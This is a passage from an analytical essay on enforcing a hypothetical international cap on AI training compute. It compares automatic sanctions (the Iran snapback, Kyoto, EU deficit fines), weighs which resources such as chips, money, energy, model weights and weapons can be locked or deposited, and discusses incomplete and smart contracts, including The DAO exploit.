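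The reversed vote made fines much harder to block. In 2016 the euro had 19 members, so ministers from the other 18 would have voted on a fine for Spain. Under an ordinary vote, Germany, France and any third country could have blocked it. Under the reversed vote, those three would have needed at least seven more governments, and the whole group would have had to represent 65% of the population of the voting countries.

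The sanctions were tested on 12 July 2016, when EU finance ministers found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. Spain's deficit in 2015 had been 5.1% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%. Portugal's had been 4.4%, although its deadline for getting below 3% had passed. The standard fine would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

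The rules let a government ask for a smaller fine, and Portugal and Spain both did. On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing their difficult economic conditions, past reforms and new promises. The ministers accepted this in August and gave Portugal until the end of 2016 and Spain until 2018 to correct their deficits. The reversed vote now made the cancellation harder to overturn, because a minister who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's figure.

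A second automatic sanction ended the same way. The ministers' finding obliged the Commission to propose suspending part of the two countries' EU development funds. The Commission discussed this with the European Parliament for some months, then concluded in November that a suspension was no longer necessary.

EU finance ministers never fined a government for an excessive deficit in the euro's first 25 years, although in 2011 the excessive deficit procedure was open against 24 of the EU's 27 members. They did impose two small fines for past misreporting of statistics by regional authorities, €19 million on Spain in 2015 and €27 million on Austria in 2018.

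The reversed vote had moved the power to waive sanctions from the ministers to the Commission, which proved just as reluctant to impose them. In May 2016 an interviewer asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why France had so often escaped the rules. He answered, "because it is France." In 2024 the EU cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP for every six months of inaction, partly in the hope that the Commission would be more willing to impose a smaller one.

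Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP in 2016, and Spain's fell below 3% in 2018. Much of the decline came from economic growth. But Spain had also promised to collect more corporate tax in its plea against the fine, and in autumn 2016 it changed the law to make large companies pay more tax in advance.

### Why the penalties stopped short

| | UN sanctions on Iran | Kyoto deduction for Canada | EU deficit fines |
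|---|---|---|---|
| Could the target leave? | It could leave the nuclear deal but not escape the sanctions | Yes, on a year's notice and at no charge | Only by leaving the EU |
| Who carried out the penalty? | Each state, through its own laws | The Enforcement Branch would have cut the next allowance, which Canada then had to respect | The Commission had to recommend a fine, and the offender had to pay it |
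| Could anyone cancel it? | The Council, unless a permanent member vetoed the new resolution | The parties, by a three-quarters majority, if the procedure had been unfair | The Commission, by recommending zero |
| Did conduct change? | Iran made one concession before the sanctions returned and reduced cooperation afterwards | No | Deficits fell, but mostly for other reasons |

Of the three penalties, the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was the hardest to cancel and the only one that took effect. The EU had the strongest hold on its members, since leaving would harm any of them far more than a fine, but it left the Commission free to excuse an offender. The Kyoto Protocol's deduction was almost as hard to cancel as the snapback, but Canada could avoid it by withdrawing from the protocol.

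All three systems automated only the decision to impose a penalty. The restored sanctions had no agreed observer. Kyoto's penalty depended on the offender's later cooperation, and a deficit fine would have required payment from a government that was already short of money.

### Does the default still shift bargaining power?

A defender of these rules would answer that a penalty can work without ever taking effect, because governments negotiate considering what will happen if they fail to agree. When the default is a sanction, the target has to offer something to avoid it.

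The size of this effect can be estimated. Let L be what the sanction would cost the target if everyone applied it, q the chance that it begins, and s the share of its full force that it would have in practice. Let c be what it would cost the target to leave the arrangement and escape. The most that the target should concede to avoid the sanction is then

the smaller of q × s × L and c

Suppose the full sanction would cost the target $100 billion (L). If an ordinary vote to impose it has a 5% chance of passing (q), and states would apply it at half force, the threat is worth $2.5 billion. If the sanction instead takes effect unless states vote to block it, and this raises q to 90%, the threat is worth $45 billion, even at half force. But if the target can leave the agreement at a cost of $1 billion, it should concede no more than that.

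The Iranian case gives some support to defenders of automatic sanctions. The E3 offered to delay the snapback if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious talks. On 9 September 2025, twelve days after the notification, Iran signed an inspections agreement with the IAEA in Cairo. Its foreign minister also told the Council that he had reached an understanding with his French counterpart, but that the Europeans had dropped it under American pressure. The timing of the Cairo agreement suggests that the deadline helped, though Iran might have signed anyway. Russia and China also had to bargain for an extension, whereas under the ordinary rule they could have vetoed the sanctions.

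The concession was too small to satisfy the E3, and the formula may explain why Iran did not offer more. The chance that UN sanctions would return was high, but L was low because American sanctions had already done most of the damage that UN sanctions could do. Iran had also just been bombed, and a government that expects another attack may value an uninspected stockpile more than sanctions relief.

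The E3's right to use the snapback would have ended on 18 October 2025, and Iran would then have kept its sanctions relief permanently. They could hold the threat in reserve during talks beyond that date only if the Council agreed to an extension. They kept some leverage after using the snapback, because the restored sanctions have no end date and any permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them. Security Council Report describes their removal as part of a possible settlement between Iran and the United States, so Iran may still have to make concessions to get them lifted.

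In the EU, the clearest sign that the threat of sanctions gave the Commission bargaining power came from Italy. Late in 2018 the Commission threatened a procedure over Italy's debt, and the government cut its planned deficit for 2019 from 2.4% of GDP to 2.04%. Investors were demanding higher interest on Italian bonds at the same time, which may have persuaded Rome more than the distant prospect of a fine. For Spain in 2016, the fine was 0.2% of GDP, while getting the deficit below 3% required a cut of more than 2% of GDP, so a government that considered only the money would have chosen the fine.

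Kyoto shows the limit of the defender's argument. Canada stood to lose almost nothing by leaving, so the size of the deduction did not affect what anyone could get from Canada in negotiation.

For a cap on AI training, a reversed vote would work badly between A and B alone. If A's gold deposit went to B unless both voted to stop it, B could take it by making an unfounded accusation. If the forfeiture required A's consent, A could always block it. Neutral members would need to hold the deciding votes. For example, once the inspectors found a violation, a panel of nine could let the forfeiture proceed unless six members voted to stop it.

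The inspectors' mandate should also continue by default until both sides agree to end it. If it needed renewing every year by consent, A could refuse, as Russia and China did with the expert panel, and its deposit would be safe because nobody could show a breach. To close the way out that Canada used, A should be able to leave the agreement but not withdraw its deposit until the inspectors have checked everything it did up to the day it left.

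## Which resources can a machine lock?

The Kyoto Protocol could reduce Canada's emissions allowance, but Canadians still controlled the power stations and cars that produced the emissions. A cap on AI training would have the same weakness if its locks and deposits covered only things that A could hide, copy or replace.

Whether locking a resource can bind its owner, A, depends on five properties. The parties must be able to count the resource, because A can't show that it has locked everything if nobody knows how much A had. Someone must be able to keep A from using the resource. For a deposit, someone other than A must also be able to hold it. The resource must be hard to copy, since A loses nothing by handing over a file if A keeps a duplicate. It must also be slow to replace, because if A can buy or build a substitute in six months, the lock binds A for six months at most.

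Whether a six-month lock is long enough depends on the promise. A's 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach the cap, so it would interrupt that run. A promise never to attack B would need a lock lasting decades.

### Compute

Compute does well on these tests because few companies can make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They also think that factories for frontier chips are too large and complex for any state to build one secretly at present.

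Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a cap into three problems: keeping registered chips within the rules, getting every new chip onto the register, and finding chips that are already hidden. The first is manageable because the operator can cut the power to the whole building if all else fails, and the second because the few suppliers can halt production. Neither remedy helps with a data centre that nobody knows about. Both are also drastic, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside whether governments would agree to them.

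The number of hidden chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million frontier chips. That figure probably counts H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*).

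Epoch AI has located only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, but it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it estimates that five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Chinese customers have about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners have the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the ceiling is high, since a million chips could reach the cap in three days.

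Even when the owner of chips is known, their location may not be. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres of that size need cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a 2,000-square-metre site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw a steady load day and night.

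The table shows how long a site of each size would need to exceed a cap, using the chips from the earlier example, which run at 40% of 10^15 operations a second.

| Chips at the site | Power | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large plant that is difficult to conceal | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
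| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

With a cap of 10^26, a cheat whose site was too small for satellites to detect reliably would need most of a year for one run, which gives whistleblowers and spies some time. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the absolute limit between 10^24 and 10^27. At 10^24, a site with a tenth of the chips that satellites can reliably detect could break the limit in a month. The proposal with that limit therefore includes monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

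Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24 in about four and a half. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities could fall at a different rate. A and B would still have to keep lowering the cap to guard against the same danger.

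Finding hidden capacity is therefore the first of the three problems to become insoluble as the cap falls. A register can track individual chips however low the cap is, though this costs more. But each time the cap falls, smaller buildings matter, and there are far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if the cheat also disguises the site.

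Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cheat could also spread a large training run over several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would match A's 100,000 chips if the links between them didn't slow the work too much. They therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors could begin with visits, chip counts and security cameras, which need no new technology.

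American export controls give some idea of how well such tracking works when buyers resist it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and enough for six clusters the size of A's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI scaled this up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and combined the result with a second estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales.

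Trade statistics also suggest large leaks. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified university purchases as another likely route. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

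Location checks would help with some of this. CSET's researchers expect the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but say nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Older chips are especially difficult to check. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports behind Nvidia's tracking tool work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Epoch AI thinks most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the older Hopper generation.

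Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that somebody will get around any single point of control. The smuggling figures support this, but an agreement should be evaded less than an export ban, because dealers in China can legally resell smuggled chips today, whereas under a cap their own government would have promised to stop them. If that government wanted to cheat, though, the chips already smuggled in would be the obvious ones to leave off its register.

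Chips pass the remaining tests fairly well. A can't copy them, and another state can hold them while A uses them over a network, so they could serve as a deposit. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in the first year of an agreement, a lock fitted only to the chips that existed at the start would cover a third of the world's AI compute by the end of that year.

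### Money

Money is the easiest resource for someone else to hold. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze took days, and Russia couldn't undo it. But Russia had moved part of its reserves into gold at home and Chinese currency, which the freeze didn't reach. The war continued, and high energy prices gave Russia a current-account surplus of more than $220 billion in 2022.

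A deposit can avoid the first of these problems, because A hands over an agreed sum and nobody needs to find the rest of its wealth. The sum should be in gold or in another country's currency or bonds, since A's central bank can create its own currency at will. Replacement is the harder problem. An economy that produces $30 trillion a year earns the value of a $22.2 billion deposit in about six and a half hours. If advanced AI multiplied that economy by ten, this would take 39 minutes.

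Patell and Guest make this point about the United States. A sum that would hurt to lose today could be trivial once the country has powerful AI, and the deposit must still deter it then. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that growth can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Increases would depend on A continuing to pay, the kind of promise Iran stopped keeping in 1992. Artefacts avoid that problem, but a government bent on dominating its rivals might be willing to lose them.

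Money can therefore secure an agreement about ordinary commercial gains better than one about AI itself. The threat of losing money most deters a party that expects to stay about as rich as it is, but if A broke the cap, it would do so because it expected to become much richer.

### Energy

An electricity supplier can measure what it delivers and can stop a training run immediately by cutting the supply. In January 2022, for example, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off the country's registered cryptocurrency miners because of a shortage. Officials had estimated a few months earlier that unregistered miners were using about twice as much electricity as registered ones. The grid operator could cut off the registered miners with an order, but it had to find the unregistered ones first.

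Kazakhstan was acting on its own territory. B has no switch on A's grid, and could cut A's supply only if A imported electricity or fuel from B or its allies. Russia tried this on Ukraine in a dispute over gas prices and debts. It stopped deliveries for Ukraine's own use on 1 January 2009, and by 7 January no Russian gas was crossing Ukraine to the rest of Europe. Ukraine had filled its underground stores and managed fairly well. Bulgaria was not involved in the dispute, but it received almost all its gas through Ukraine and had little in reserve, so homes went cold and factories closed. Gas deliveries resumed on 20 January.

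Stored fuel protected Ukraine, and it could protect a data centre too. Backup generators usually have only enough diesel for a day or two, not for a 29-day run, but an operator who expected a cut could store more. Gas turbines like those xAI has run beside its data centre in Memphis depend on a pipeline, which a supplier can close. But a nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more without refuelling, long enough for A to complete the forbidden run many times over.

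The other obstacle is that a power cut wide enough to reach a hidden data centre would also reach hospitals, water pumps and heating on A's grid. A's government could give the data centre priority over all of them. The threat would be hard to believe, because B would have to harm millions of people to stop one computation, and the cut could provoke a war.

Cutting power only to A's registered data centres has better prospects. If each had a separate supply and a breaker attended by inspectors from both sides, the inspectors could stop the chips without cutting off anyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as their last resort for registered chips, which is partly why they gather the chips into monitored buildings. The breaker works much like a lock on the chips and likewise depends on a complete register. A's government could also send soldiers to turn the power back on, though B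 would know at once.

### Knowledge

Knowledge fails the copying test most clearly. Suppose that A has already trained a forbidden model and B demands that A surrender it. A would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A could give that drive to a custodian and keep a copy on another, and no inspection could prove that the second drive didn't exist.

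A lock can still keep weights from spreading before anyone has copied them, but nobody can recall weights that a company has published. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding a model so closely that its weights never leave one data centre, and then monitoring that data centre. One way to do this would be to limit outgoing data. Text needs very little capacity, so the limit could be low. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost twelve days of uninterrupted transmission to steal the terabyte. Scher and Thiergart list security against theft among the things developers need to start on early. Such security protects against thieves better than against the owner, though, because A's own government could order the guards to make a copy.

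Algorithms are even harder to contain. The idea behind a more efficient training method may fit on a page, and a researcher can remember it and take it to another employer. B also can't give such an idea back after learning it.

Knowledge doesn't work as an ordinary deposit because the depositor still has it, but it can serve as a hostage. In Schelling's story, a kidnapper's victim confesses a damaging secret, which the kidnapper can reveal if the victim breaks his promise. A might likewise give a custodian the details of its best training methods, to publish if A broke the cap. A could still use the methods after publication and would lose only its lead. The custodian could carry out this penalty only once, and the secret would lose value as others made the same discoveries. A would also have to trust the custodian not to read the methods.

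The best argument that knowledge can be taken away concerns unwritten know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers. The physics of the bomb was widely known, but the designers also depended on judgement they had acquired by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped for long enough and the last of these people retired, the ability to design such weapons could partly disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

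They supported this with the history of the early bomb programmes. The United States took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to its first test. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years after starting in earnest in August 1945. Britain took almost six years after deciding to build a bomb in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If written knowledge were enough, the later programmes should have been much quicker. But part of the delay came from the slow work of making plutonium and enriched uranium, so the comparison overstates the effect of missing know-how.

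A later case supports their article. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material in its W76 nuclear warheads, around the end of the Cold War. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material didn't come out right. They found that the original had owed its properties to an impurity that modern purification removed. Nobody had known that the impurity mattered. The engineers eventually succeeded, after a delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

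Unwritten knowledge can fade, so A and B would probably lose some of theirs during a long halt to advanced training. Neither could rely on this loss as a lock, because forgetting takes decades, whereas A's chips need 29 days, and no one can check how much A's engineers have forgotten. AI development skills are also easier to maintain than bomb design skills were. Programmers leave working code and records of past runs, and they could keep practicing many of the same skills on smaller permitted models.

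### Armed force

States lock their own most dangerous weapons. A permissive action link is a device inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these links in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with few American guards nearby. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes.

Patell and Guest cite these links as evidence that a weapon can carry a credible lock, but point out that the links restrain individuals and not the armed forces as a whole. The government that owns the weapon also has the code and can make the lock useless. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

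Locks once helped separate a state from the weapons on its soil. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, but Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996, partly because of the locks and partly in return for money, reactor fuel and security assurances. It had its own missile factories and nuclear engineers, so it might have replaced the locks in time. Moscow had fitted the locks when the weapons were its own, whereas B would have to persuade A to accept locks on A's existing arsenal, and A would fear being unable to defend itself if B attacked.

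The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way round this fear in the 1980s. He observed that the weapons needed for defence had always also been useful for attack, and suggested "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent or limit their offensive use. Such a weapon would fire only after its sensors detected an enemy attack. A could then protect itself without threatening B, and no outside party would have to hold a code.

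Patell and Guest point out that B would have to be sure that A couldn't remove the constraints, that A wasn't building replacements, and that most of A's arsenal was constrained, since otherwise A could attack with the rest. By its government's count, Ukraine increased its yearly production of drones from a few thousand in 2022 to more than two million in 2024, so a country may be able to build a new drone arsenal quickly.

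Either side could also fool the sensors. A could stage a false attack on itself to unlock its weapons for a first strike, or B could disguise a real attack so that A's defences stayed locked. When A and B negotiated what should count as an attack, each would have a reason to argue for a definition it secretly knew how to fool.

A simpler constraint is harder to fool. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself if it enters the rival's airspace, which requires only that it track its own location. But such a missile couldn't be used to retaliate either, so a state that relied on the threat of retaliation would be unlikely to accept the constraint for more than a small part of its arsenal.

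A penalty could also take the place of a lock. If sensors detected a first strike by A, a switch would automatically cut the power to A's military data centres or disable some of its other weapons. This would leave A free to use its full arsenal for defence, but B could try to trigger the switch by forging evidence of a strike. Forging an authenticated message is probably harder than jamming one, but with physical sensors such as radar, producing a false signal may be easier than perfect concealment. As with active shields, A could also build new weapons without the switch.

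Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of this today. They add that even an imperfect constraint would give B less to fear if it made a first strike likely to fail while leaving defence likely to succeed. This is a more modest aim than locking A's armed forces, but it would still require inspectors who know what weapons A has.

### The five tests compared

| Resource | Can the parties count it? | Can someone keep A from using it? | Can someone else hold it? | Can A copy it? | How fast can A replace it? |
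|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly, but perhaps a million H100-equivalents have no known owner | Yes, on registered chips | Yes, and A can still use it remotely | No | Slowly if suppliers refuse to sell, unless smugglers fill the gap |
| Money | The deposit, yes; A's total wealth, only roughly | Yes, once it is abroad | Yes, easily | No, unless it is A's own currency | Quickly if A grows rich |
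| Energy | Yes on a shared grid, less well on site | Yes at a registered site; elsewhere only by harming civilians | Fuel, yes; a running supply, only if A imports it | No | In days with stored fuel, in months or years with new power stations |
| Model weights and algorithms | No | Only before A has a copy | Only as a secret to publish | Yes, almost free | At once from a copy |
| Unwritten know-how | No | Only by stopping the work for many years | No | Slowly, by training people | Over years, by reinvention |
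| Armed force | Large weapons, yes; drones and software, poorly | By A itself; by B only with A's consent | Rarely, because A would be defenceless | Software, yes; weapons, no | In months for drones, in years for nuclear weapons |

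## What happens when the agreement did not foresee the case?

Suppose A and B had drafted their cap of 10^26 operations in 2020, when developers trained language models mainly on text that people had written. Developers now also have a model produce large numbers of practice problems and attempted solutions, then train it on the best of them. A's next model might need 2 × 10^26 operations to produce the practice material and 4 × 10^25 for the training itself. A would be well under the cap if only training counts, but at 2.4 times the cap if producing the practice material counts too. The agreement doesn't settle which to count, because its drafters didn't know about the method.

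### The right to decide in the gaps

Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every case an incomplete contract. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Hart shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2016. People can't foresee every event, and bargaining over all the events they can foresee would cost too much when most will never happen. Some terms would also be useless because no outsider could tell whether their conditions had been met.

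When a contract has no term for a situation, someone still has to decide what happens. Grossman and Hart called the right to decide the residual right of control, and in business it normally belongs to whoever owns the asset. For example, a power station's contract with the coal mine next door might fix the price and tonnage but not how much ash the coal may contain. If the mine is a separate company, it can charge extra for cleaner coal, but if the power station owns the mine, it can order cleaner coal. Someone deciding whether to build an expensive boiler beside the mine would want to know who holds that right.

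With ordinary chips, A has the residual right, so it can decide that practice material doesn't count, and B can only protest. With locked chips, A still owns the hardware, but the people who can change the ruleset decide what counts.

### What automation takes away

In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, Sklaroff (2017) argues that parties to ordinary contracts cope with gaps by writing vague terms and by choosing not to enforce the terms they have, and that smart contracts allow neither.

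A company that hires a sales agent can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts". If the two disagree, a court decides what was reasonable, using hindsight and knowledge of the trade. A computer can't apply such a term, because it needs a condition that is definitely true or false when the program runs.

Sklaroff's best example is a dispute between two companies in the blockchain industry. R3, a software company, had agreed to help the payments company Ripple win customers and to negotiate a longer partnership. In return, it received an option to buy 5 billion units of Ripple's currency at $0.0085 each. By September 2017 the price had risen to $0.20, which made the option worth about $1 billion. Ripple asked a court to cancel it, arguing that R3 hadn't negotiated in good faith, and R3 replied that Ripple had no right to cancel. With a smart contract,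 R3 could have used the option immediately. But Ripple would hardly have signed one without spelling out all of R3's duties, and a duty to negotiate in good faith can't be written as code.

The choice not to enforce a contract matters once it is running. Suppose a supplier delivers poor goods and makes up for it by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. They can agree to this over the phone if they have a written contract, but a smart contract needs a new program unless they anticipated this concession when they wrote the first one.

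A and B would want the same freedom. If a faulty counter let one of A's training runs go half a percent over the cap, B might accept an apology to save the agreement, but the program would take A's $22.2 billion deposit anyway. Forgiveness has drawbacks too, as the European Union found when it repeatedly excused governments that borrowed too much. If one company abuses another's forgiveness, the other can still go to court or take its business elsewhere. States have no such court, so they have more reason than Sklaroff's companies to give up some discretion.

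### When rigidity helps

Flexibility also lets one party reopen a deal after the other has spent money relying on it, which economists call hold-up. Suppose A scraps $20 billion of unlocked chips and replaces them with locked ones. B then refuses to approve the next update unless A opens its military bases to inspectors. A may have to give in. If A foresees such a demand before the swap, it may keep its old chips.

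Courts find it hard to distinguish a hold-up from an honest response to changed circumstances. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) discusses a case that reached an American appeals court in 1902. A salmon company had shipped fishermen to Alaska, where they refused to work unless it doubled their basic pay for the season from $50 to $100. The first court upheld the new wage, but the appeals court threw it out. Later research found that the fishermen may honestly have thought the company's nets were worn out, but also that the catch that year was exceptionally large.

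Holden and Malani use Apple and Corning, which makes glass for iPhones, to show how the fear of hold-up can prevent profitable investments. In their invented figures, each company can spend $5 on an improvement. Apple's would raise the value of a unit of glass from $32 to $40, and Corning's would cut the cost of making it from $16 to $10. If both invest, the deal yields $40 − $10 − $5 − $5 = $20. But if they expect to renegotiate the price afterwards and split any gain equally, Corning would spend $5 to keep $3 of its $6 saving, and Apple would spend $5 to keep $4 of its $8 increase in value. Neither invests, so the deal yields only $32 − $16 = $16.

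The remedy is to fix the order of bargaining in advance. Apple makes one final offer, and Corning can either accept it or insist on a default deal, which amounts to supplying five-sixths of the order for $23.33. The default is worth $10 to Corning whether or not it invests, so a slight change in the terms would make Corning prefer to invest. Apple must leave Corning $10 but keeps the rest, including the full $8 from its own improvement, so it invests too.

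This works only if Apple can't make a second offer. A smart contract could fine Apple for trying to make one and send the money to random accounts. It could publish the keys to those accounts so that anyone could take the money, and neither company could then return it. If a court ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the code could raise the fine by the same amount.

Parties who know too little to design such a scheme can still ban all renegotiation. Holden and Malani advise this only if the parties expect to lose more from hold-up than from inflexibility. If A and B see a 20% chance of a hold-up costing $20 billion, a ban saves them $4 billion on average. But if there is also a 50% chance of an unforeseen change that would cost them $12 billion under the old terms, the ban costs them $6 billion on average, and they should stay flexible. AI changes so quickly that 50% is probably too low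 for an agreement lasting several years.

The program would also have to detect secret side deals. Holden and Malani would give it access to the companies' messages and accounts, but they admit it would miss in-person conversations. A and B would never allow a program to read their diplomatic cables.

Gans makes a narrower case for smart contracts, which he thinks work best when the facts are easy to check. A foreign buyer can put the payment for goods in escrow, and the shipping company's delivery record can release the money. This protects the seller from a buyer who won't pay, but not the buyer from a seller who ships rubbish, because the record shows only that something arrived.

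For disputes over quality, Gans proposes a system of fines that makes lying unprofitable. In his example, the price is $15 and good-quality goods are worth $30 to the buyer. If the buyer falsely claims they are bad and the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays the seller $6 and can then keep the goods for $10. That comes to $16, when an honest buyer would have paid $15. A seller who ships worthless goods and challenges a true complaint loses even more. But the system relies on both parties knowing the truth, and B doesn't know what A's data centres have done.

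A and B could follow Gans by automating only what is easy to check, such as whether a monthly report arrived on time or whether an order to move the gold carries the right signatures. People would still have to decide whether practice material counts as training. Gans also doubts that a blockchain can stop parties from renegotiating when the stakes are high. Three years earlier, in 2016, most Ethereum users had accepted a change to the blockchain that returned money drained from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract.

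### The DAO

The DAO, the Ethereum fund that an attacker drained in 2016, had no managers. Its name stood for "decentralized autonomous organization", and it ran as a smart contract. People who sent it ether received tokens that let them vote on its investments. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016 it collected about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, or about 14% of all the ether in existence. According to the fund's website, the code prevailed over any description of it in ordinary language.

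Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave by moving their share into a new fund. The code did this in three steps:

```
1  move the investor's share into a new fund
2  pay the investor any reward owed    <-- the attacker's program asks for another split
3  set the investor's balance to zero
```

On Ethereum, an account that receives a payment can be a program that runs when the money arrives. The attacker wrote a program that responded to the payment in step 2 by requesting another split. The code had not yet reached step 3, so the original balance was unchanged and the code moved the same share again. With a balance of 100 ether, ten rounds would yield 1,000. On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth around $60 million, into a new fund. Volunteers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

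The code also blocked withdrawals from a new fund for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed an update that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They then proposed changing the ledger itself. In an informal poll, about 87% of the votes favoured the change, though the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether into a refund contract, without a signature from the attacker or anyone else who controlled it. Investors could then exchange their tokens for ether.

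A minority refused to install the new software and continued the unaltered ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who owned ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers. On Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the 3.6 million ether.

The two sides disagreed about what the investors had agreed to. An open letter that claimed to come from the attacker, though nobody has proved who wrote it, argued that the code was the whole contract, that it allowed repeated splits, and that taking the ether back would be theft. Supporters of Ethereum Classic could reach a similar conclusion without approving of the attacker. As Sklaroff describes their view, "code is law" even when it works in a way nobody expected, and reversing transactions exposes the currency to the political influence that blockchains were supposed to end. Those who supported the change thought that the investors had joined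 a fund from which each could take out only their own share, and that the code was a faulty attempt to write this down.

The attacker had the better argument from the website's terms, but supporters of the change more accurately described what investors thought they were buying. The people running the network's computers decided the matter, so in Hart's terms they held the residual right. They didn't use it consistently. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets depended on, which froze more than 500,000 ether, and the people running the computers declined to change the ledger to release it. If A and B kept their deposits on a public blockchain, they could not know in advance whether strangers would correct a mistake.

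### Rules that expire

Chips need a regular procedure for updating their rules, because a fixed compute limit permits more capable models as training grows more efficient. Aarne and Petrie think this problem is less serious than it looks. Better methods also help developers with more chips, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Governing only the most advanced models might therefore be enough, even if the threshold keeps moving. But their argument depends on someone being allowed to build larger models. A cap would stop A and B from doing so while everyone with fewer chips caught up.

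A and B could agree in advance that the cap will fall automatically. A schedule based on the eight-month halving time would bring it down to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. But that cap will be twice as high as it should be if the true halving time is six months, and half as high as it should be if it is twelve. A schedule also can't define what counts as training, so people will still have to revise the rules.

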